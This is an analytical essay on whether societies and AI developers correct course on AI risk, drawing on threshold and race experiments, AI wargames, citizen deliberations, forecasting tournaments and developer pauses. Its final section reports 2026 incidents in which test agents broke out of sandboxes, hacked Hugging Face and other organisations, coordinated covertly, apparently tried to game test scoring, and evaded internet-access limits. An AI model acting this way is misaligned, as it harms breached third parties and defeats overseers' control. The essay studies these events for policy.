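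Both kinds of uncertainty apply to superintelligence. People disagree about whether losing control of it would kill everyone or do some smaller but still terrible harm, and about how capable a system would have to be before anyone could lose control of it. If Barrett and Dannenberg's result carries over, uncertainty about capability is the bigger obstacle to cooperation. Two governments that agreed superintelligence could kill everyone might still keep building more capable models, each thinking that its own next model probably wouldn't be the one to do it.

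Barrett and Dannenberg found in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the tipping point is small and fails when it is large, with a fairly sharp line between the two. With the payoffs of their 2012 game, that line would fall at a range of about 16 chips, such as 142 to 158. A player gains from buying another expensive chip only if the range is that narrow. Experts who can't agree whether the danger from AI is 1% or 50% are unlikely to pin down where it begins so precisely.

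*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage builds up gradually. So warning governments of a point of no return may still help even if nobody can locate it, though it probably won't be enough.

A known threshold has its own dangers. The groups that needed 150 chips bought 151 on average, which left almost no margin for error. If scientists announced that AI was safe up to a certain level of capability and were slightly wrong, companies that trusted them might exceed the real limit. One person can also make a group fail. In both groups that failed despite knowing exactly what they needed, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised.

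Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing what countries gain by staying out of an agreement, instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did this by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. For AI, the countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to anyone who rejected common safety rules. A country would then have a reason to join even if it thought the danger was far off, as long as it expected most others to join.

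### A race in which only the winner is at risk

The best source for an experiment with an actual race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

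The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had been unsafe in every round risked a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. A winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither was confirmed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but in the main sample of 338 people, about 56% of choices were unsafe at both levels. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to influence how often they chose unsafe development, but attitudes, measured by which of six coin-flip bets each person chose, didn't predict this. Barrett and Dannenberg had similarly found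 that students who disliked risk bought about as many chips as the others.

In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, 64% of choices were unsafe. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for players' age, sex, nationality and taste for gambles. More than two-thirds of the players recruited later were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in the 60% version, and the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

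The prize may explain part of this result, and probability neglect, the tendency to ignore how large a risk is, may explain the rest. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and your rival always plays safely. If you do the same, you tie and earn 59 units. If you make just one unsafe move, you win the whole prize by half a step. Allowing for the risk, you can then expect 103 units when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, so one unsafe move is very tempting at either level. However, if both players are unsafe throughout, each can expect about 27 units at 60% and only 7 at 90%. People therefore had some reason to be more careful at the higher level, but apparently they weren't.

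After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose unsafely if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, which means the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time.

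This could mean that recklessness spreads from one rival to the other, as pessimists about races expect, or some pairs may consist of two reckless people, whose unsafe moves would occur together even if neither was responding to the other. The preregistered statistical model allows each pair its own general level of recklessness. In that model the coefficient falls to 0.28, so the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

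The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, being behind went with more unsafe choices, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one of the two full versions of the main analysis and not significant in the other. Researchers who check many patterns will usually find one that barely reaches significance by chance. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, those in the lead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again.

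The researchers also built a mathematical model in which players copy strategies that earn more, and it roughly reproduces the results. They chose the model's strategies after seeing how people had played, so this match isn't independent evidence. Han received funding for the study from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the paper openly reports the predictions it got wrong.

The experiment needs a preregistered replication before anyone relies on it. To find out whether falling behind makes people reckless, researchers could give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start. Any difference in behavior would then come from the player's position, not from the kind of person who tends to end up there.

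Even a perfect replication of the experiment would leave out the shared loss, because a careful player in this game is completely safe however reckless her rival is. If an AI disaster killed everyone, her care would protect her only from her own mistakes, so she would have less reason to give up the prize but a much better reason to want an agreement. Players in the experiment could not negotiate one and had no reason to mind a rival's setback.

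We can't tell from theory which effect would be larger. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that, in its basic model, the United States and China would sabotage each other's AI programmes, but that adding a shared existential risk could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Officials and experts playing rivals

Role-playing exercises include both the race and the shared danger, and some players know how governments work. The best-known one about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play countries such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris whose 12 players were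 former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies generally ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most powerful system. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down, usually because a government stepped in, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Nearly all the games that ended well involved some kind of coordination.

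These bleak findings are much weaker evidence than 43 controlled experiments would be. They come from the memories of the three people who ran the games, and a war over Taiwan is easier to remember than a compromise. Words like "generally" and "often" could also mean quite different numbers of games. Most importantly, the organisers designed the game around a race, partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risk, so we would expect players to race often.

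The moderator also decides much of what happens. In the Paris session, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The moderator may be right, and the possibility is a useful warning to anyone who wants to use access to chips to make countries cooperate, but this is only the moderator's view of what China would do.

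Players may be poor substitutes for the people they represent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. They would presumably find it harder still to act like a member of China's Politburo. In *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, a player in a different exercise thought the Chinese team could have been bolder and should have pushed for a deal earlier. That player had also played in a game that began with an unusually cautious American government leading an international pause. An organiser can make cooperation much more likely by choosing such a starting point.

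RAND, an American research institute, has since run several exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise, Two Moonshots. Players advised an American president who had learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for help.

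Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Everyone had read the same intelligence reports, so their different fears seem to have shaped their advice, much as the two-player game would predict. But the exercise couldn't show whether an understanding was possible, because the players were all advising the American side.

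In Robot Insurgency, another of RAND's scenarios, AI agents launch a cyberattack across the world. RAND's report on it, *Infinite Potential*, found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The money games leave out this uncertainty about who is to blame, because students who lost €15 knew that their own group had bought too few chips. A government hit by a rogue AI might think its rival had attacked it, and retaliate against the country whose help it needed.

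The exercises with the most senior players have mostly not tested whether rivals cooperate. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants who included senior American officials. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of their own country's cabinet. These exercises may well prepare governments for a crisis, but they provide little evidence about rivalry because the officials in each one were all on the same side.

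### A better experiment

Researchers could combine the useful parts of these games. Four players would race for a prize, and each unsafe move would add to a danger they all shared. If the total danger passed a threshold, all four would lose everything, including the prize. Researchers could compare this with a version in which only the winner could suffer the loss, to see what difference sharing it makes.

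The researchers would vary three conditions at random:

- whether players know exactly where the line is, or only that it lies somewhere in a wide range;
- whether they can talk and make promises;
- whether they can pay to inspect each other's moves.

Inspection needs a separate test because Fernández Domingos and Han showed all their players what the rival had just done, while real companies can often hide their actions. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, by contrast, didn't learn whether anyone had broken a promise until it was too late to respond.

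Such an experiment is affordable. If inspection raises the share of groups that avoid disaster from 25% to 50%, researchers would need about 58 groups with inspection and 58 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They could test the other two conditions on the same groups, so 464 people would be enough, not many more than Barrett and Dannenberg recruited.

If players held back when they knew where the line was but raced when they didn't, even with inspections, governments would have good reason to doubt that talks and monitoring without penalties could stop an AI race. If inspections restored cooperation even when players didn't know where the line was, governments would have a strong case for spending heavily on ways to verify what rivals are doing. The real pauses by AI developers in 2026 can't separate these effects, because nobody randomly assigned what each company knew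 about its rivals.

The organisers of role-playing exercises could use the same method at little extra cost. Officials from different countries could play their own governments. The organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups exactly where the danger begins, then record every agreement and whether it held.

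## Does deliberation correct errors about risk?

A government needs a roughly accurate idea of the danger whether it trusts its rivals or races them, and so do the voters who put pressure on it. Many people who expect societies to correct course put their hopes in deliberation, meaning structured discussion in which people hear balanced evidence and give reasons before judging. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), its defenders want people to have the relevant information, meet as equals and be willing to change their minds when they hear a better argument. They don't think adding up what everyone already wanted is enough to make a collective decision legitimate. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes one common method, the deliberative poll, as aiming to show what the entire public would think under good conditions.

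A fair discussion can still reach the wrong answer. An assembly could treat every member with respect and conclude that superintelligence is harmless, or that it will certainly kill everyone next year. To judge whether deliberation corrects errors about risk, we need to know whether people's estimates moved closer to the truth, not just whether they changed.

### How discussion helps and how it goes wrong

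Discussion works best when people can recognise the right answer once they hear it. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, but 75% of small groups did. A member who saw the answer could explain it, and the others could check it.

Having to give reasons also exposes assumptions. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers were especially likely to leave out premises about what is good or bad. Someone taking part in the conversation can ask about a missing premise, which a podcast listener can't do.

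A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters, but copying or a shared bias can remove that advantage. Suppose 11 people vote on whether an AI system is safe to release, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 75% of the time. If ten of them copy whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 60% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, and their errors are otherwise independent, the majority will be right only 25% of the time, less often than any one of them alone.

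People often copy the answers of those around them. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines, which hardly anyone gets wrong alone. When several actors gave the same wrong answer first, participants agreed with them about a third of the time. They did so much less often when even one other person gave the right answer. This is a good reason to include both worriers and sceptics in every group, and to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks.

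Groups also tend to talk about what everybody already knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies in which researchers gave each member of a group different pieces of the evidence. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full evidence. An engineer who has seen a model evade its monitors may not mention it, even if it is the most important fact anyone in the group has.

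Like-minded people tend to push each other towards more extreme views, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into small groups with others from the same city to discuss questions including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. After a short discussion, people in Boulder supported the treaty more strongly and people in Colorado Springs were more opposed. Members mostly heard new arguments for what they already believed. A safety team or a group of investors discussing AI among themselves may polarise in the same way.

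Opinions in mixed groups usually move closer together instead. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the gap between the two most extreme opinions in a group shrank in all three versions of the experiment. It shrank most among people who had prepared with an AI that prompted them to reflect. But the gap could have shrunk because people learned from each other, or just because they were being polite.

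Organisers of a discussion about superintelligence also have to decide what counts as balanced evidence. Suppose one group of well-informed people puts the risk at 20% and another puts it near 0.1%. If the organisers give both groups equal time, listeners may settle on a figure in between, regardless of which group is right.

### Whether experts are any better

One alternative is to leave the question to experts. Sunstein leans this way because he thinks they are less prone than the public to the biases that produce panic. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, disagrees, at least when the experts work for a government agency judging its own experiments.

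His main example is a particle accelerator that an American government laboratory at Brookhaven started up in 2000. Critics said it had a tiny chance of creating "strange matter" that could eventually crush the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. The physicists who reviewed the danger for the laboratory produced one model that put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, and thought this left a comfortable margin. They later revised the limit to 1 in 100,000. The agencies that regulate chemicals and drugs often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent, on average, to more than 700,000 deaths. The 1 in 10,000 figure was only an upper limit, and the physicists had other reasons to think the real risk was far smaller, but the limit they found comfortable was still much looser than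 the standard those agencies often apply.

Johnson thinks self-interest explains much of it, even though the scientists would have died too. He compares them to Mike Mullane, an astronaut who stayed by the space shuttle's windows during re-entry for the spectacular view, when his job was to be downstairs, ready to open the escape hatch. The whole crew shared the risk, but only Mullane got the extra time at the window.

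Experts may also keep other people out of the discussion. When Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942, his boss, Arthur Compton, chose not to tell the university's president. Compton later explained that the president could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer. The physicists also disagreed about what caution meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it meant assuming there would be one and preparing for it.

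Training and working in groups may not protect experts from bias. Johnson cites research that found no clear difference between individuals and groups in how much biases affect them, and he thinks groups could even make biases stronger. He also cites the legal scholar David Dana, who found no studies showing that experts are less short-sighted than other people, and notes that they tend to be more overconfident.

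Johnson and Sunstein disagree less than this suggests. Johnson accepts that agencies can regulate other people well, and that most researchers think the public is more irrational than experts. Sunstein accepts that experts sometimes keep quiet about a risk for fear of their colleagues. They mainly disagree about experts who have a stake in the answer. An AI company deciding whether its own model is safe is in a similar position to the Brookhaven laboratory, so Johnson's argument applies to it more directly than Sunstein's.

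But his history is selective. He describes physicists who wrongly dismissed nuclear fission, but not the many who correctly dismissed other alarming ideas. The Chicago reactor also did no harm. He proposes that judges review such experiments, because courts have time, hear both sides and can make people hand over documents. This is a kind of deliberation, with more power to uncover facts than any citizens' assembly has. But his argument for judges is about incentives, and he doesn't compare how accurately judges and scientists estimate risks.

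### What ordinary citizens have said about AI

Universities and governments have organised several deliberations about AI since 2025, but most were not about superintelligence. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one of the most thorough, in which 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days in November 2025 learning about AI and writing proposals, without using AI themselves.

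The organisers began with 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Only 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them said they were willing and available for all four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers partly corrected for this by adjusting the final draw, but no adjustment can show what the nine in ten who never replied would have thought.

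The assembly's 20 proposals included a federal AI office, long-term research funding, support for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. Its members also wanted to limit the decisions AI systems can make on their own, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of them. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But because the survey came before the assembly, we can't use it to judge whether four days of discussion made people more or less worried.

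To test whether deliberation corrects errors about risk, researchers need to question people before and after they deliberate, and compare them with people who didn't take part. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 deliberative poll of 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The design is good, but someone could judge a tenant-screening algorithm very well and still have no idea how dangerous superintelligence is.

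A month later the same laboratory brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to using them in medicine and finance with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Universities and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. However, the project's partners included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in selling agents, and participants discussed how to deploy agents, not whether anyone should build much more powerful ones.

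Even a large change of opinion would be hard to interpret. If people came to support a use of AI after learning more about it, they might have lost a mistaken fear, or they might have heard too little about what could go wrong.

Some questions have no correct answer for people to converge on, including what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding these questions. An assembly could reasonably conclude that a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable whatever the benefits. But forty people chosen by lot are unlikely to be able to determine in four days whether the chance is in fact 1%.

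So far, authorities have mostly treated the public's recommendations as advice. About 150 randomly selected Europeans discussed AI among other subjects and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy. The Commission said these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. In March 2026, a group appointed by Colorado's governor, rather than chosen at random, recommended how to implement the state's AI law, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state’s first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent British assembly on AI.

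Ireland may be the best place to watch. Its citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI, but in June 2026 the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up.

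### When experts and forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether debate leads well-informed people to agree about existential risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 lasted four months and had 169 participants. About half were experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war. The rest were mostly superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. Participants forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, and then in mixed teams. The institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for giving reasons that made others more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

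Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. It didn't, and few people changed their minds much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause was 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. The 6% appears to be the figure that Coleman and colleagues compared with public opinion. If the superforecasters are right, the typical American's estimate of 5% is five times too high. We therefore can't say that deliberation should correct the public without first deciding which informed group was right.

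The institute's second attempt, in 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people, some of them specialists who were worried about AI and the rest sceptics, mainly superforecasters. After about eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

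Each group had moved its estimate towards the other's by about a fifth of its own starting figure. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. At that rate, it would take another eleven such projects to bring the two estimates within a factor of two.

Participants had studied each other's arguments and could explain them, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030, and about how far to trust a long argument for something that has never happened. Their expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of the gap. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that people would have time to respond. When the question covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms from AI, the two medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

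Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the strongest cruxes to close only about one point of the twenty-percentage-point gap.

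Suppose, for example, that a sceptic thinks the danger is 0.12% and that there is a 10% chance of such a finding, which would make her raise her estimate to 1%. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to about 0.02% without the finding. Even if the testers do find the system that frightens everyone else, her estimate will still be far below 20%. This may be because she thinks many other things would also have to go wrong, rather than because she is stubborn.

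Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that it could score by mid-2025, and finds that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The typical superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025. However, people who were more accurate on the short-term questions didn't have noticeably different views about extinction.

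The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, but bad timing may not fully explain the error, because the institute's newer panel of experts seems to be making the same mistake. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel was also asked when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In results published in June 2026, the median years among those who expected this before 2100 were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Nobody knows yet whether these dates are too late. If they are, both groups are making the same error, and discussing it with each other won't help them much.

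People can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the danger. Someone surprised by how quickly AI improves should expect superintelligence sooner, but could still believe that people will keep control of it.

### An evening at Harvard

A single event can change people's estimates more than eight weeks of expert argument, but a larger change doesn't make the event a better test of deliberation. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

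About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Beforehand, they gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody interfered much with AI companies. Afterwards, the average was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

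| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have learned the most because they had the most to learn, or they may just have been the easiest to persuade because they knew the fewest replies to Soares's arguments. The experts' figures don't help much in deciding between these explanations, because only two experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and think this supports the view that they really changed their minds. But a skilled advocate can make people more confident whether or not he is right.

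Even before the talk, the audience's views were unusual compared with those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a very similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and some of those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. The event moved the audience closer to the truth if Soares was right, but further from it if the researchers were. The survey is therefore evidence that the event persuaded people, but not that it made their estimates more accurate.

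Kestin raised objections, but no second speaker argued at length that the danger is small. Soares also runs an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and he helped write the study of his own talk. His involvement is a reason for someone with nothing to gain from the result to repeat the survey, though not a reason to think the numbers are false. The paper itself lists most of these weaknesses. A fairer test would have randomly assigned half the audience to hear an equally skilled sceptic. If both halves had moved towards their speaker's view, that would have shown that such shifts are little evidence of which view is true.

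### When the best debater is a machine

Deliberation relies on sound arguments tending to win, which becomes less likely if one side is much more persuasive than the other. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Companies and campaigners could both use such a system to sway an assembly, whether to convince its members that a company's next model is safe or that it will kill them.

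Letting both sides use AI would restore some balance, but it wouldn't ensure that the side that is right wins. It also isn't obvious that organisers should keep AI out altogether. In the experiment on AI-guided reflection, people who used the AI moved in the same overall direction as those who didn't, which suggests that it didn't steer the group as a whole, though it could still have pushed individuals in opposite directions. But that experiment dealt with ordinary policies, and an AI company whose product depended on the outcome would have a reason to build a less neutral assistant.

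### Scoring discussion against what happens

To find out whether deliberation corrects errors about AI, researchers should score it against events. They could recruit people at random, pay them enough that reluctant people take part, and ask each one for probabilities on about forty questions that will have answers within a year. Will a model pass a certain benchmark? Will a developer report that a system escaped its controls? The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four conditions:

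- they get no information and no discussion;
- they read balanced materials alone;
- they read the materials and discuss them in mixed groups;
- they read the materials and discuss them with people who already agree with them.

Everyone would then answer again. Comparing the second and third conditions would show what discussion adds to reading, and comparing the last two would show how much harm polarisation does.

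Two people who disagree about a probability can improve their average forecasting score by talking and settling on the midpoint, even if they learn nothing about the event. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person says 20%, another says 60%, and the event happens. They score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. If they had both settled on 40%, they would each have scored 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, settling on 40% improves their average by the same 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.16.

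So almost any discussion that brings people's views closer together will seem to help. To show that people had learned something, researchers would have to find that a discussion group was more accurate than the plain average of the same number of people who had never talked. They would also have to repeat the experiment over several years, because if AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected in one year, any group that had talked itself into alarm would look wise.

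The researchers could also ask people to estimate the chance of extinction before and after the discussion. If discussion that reliably improved one-year forecasts also consistently raised these estimates, that would be some evidence that the public takes the danger too lightly, and if it lowered them, that the public is too afraid. Good one-year forecasts wouldn't prove that anyone was right about extinction, especially since the tournament showed no clear link between the two.

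## Did developers and governments act on the warnings of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents were a rough, unplanned test of whether people act on warnings. The harm was real, survivable and widely reported, and companies and governments had time to respond before anything worse happened.

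### The incidents

The largest incident began at OpenAI, which was testing how well its agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, many of them got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them.

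According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI had told its agents to look for ways to hack, and they were pursuing a narrow task by means nobody had authorised, so these incidents don't show that AI systems want power. But the company did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI had not released the model it used, so a rule that applies only when a company starts selling a model would have taken effect too late.

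### What the developers did

Five months before the attack, Anthropic had loosened its own promise to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to commit the company to pausing if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the version it adopted in February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the race models, in which only a company that is clearly ahead can pause without falling behind. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company that pauses only when it has a significant lead may therefore never do so.

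After the attack, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical danger in cybersecurity. However, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

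In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI progress should slow enough for safety to keep up. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, the only one of the three measures a company can carry out alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

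OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Holding back a model that is nearly ready for sale is better evidence of restraint than delaying one that doesn't exist yet, because the company gives up money it could have earned within weeks.

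OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. So the company set the standard and judged whether it had met it. An outsider couldn't easily tell whether such a pause ended because the danger was under control or because a rival was catching up.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and align them better with human values, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

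Six weeks is short compared with the years that safety research may need, but Amodei called it very substantial in such a close race. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going. The delay also came just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. *Страх от загуба на контрол* also points out that both companies had kept releasing frontier models and described their aim as moderating the pace of work rather than stopping it.

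Amodei also asked for laws requiring companies to assess the risks of a new model before they train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Safety standards would rise with capability, and a company that fell short couldn't train or deploy a more capable model.

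His most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months and needs each one to start on the next. A 60-day wait would cut its output from three generations a year to two. If AI later shortened each generation to a month, the same wait would cut output from twelve a year to four. The rule would slow development most when self-improvement was fastest, which is also when people would have the most trouble keeping up. The actual effect would be smaller, because staff could prepare the next model while they waited.

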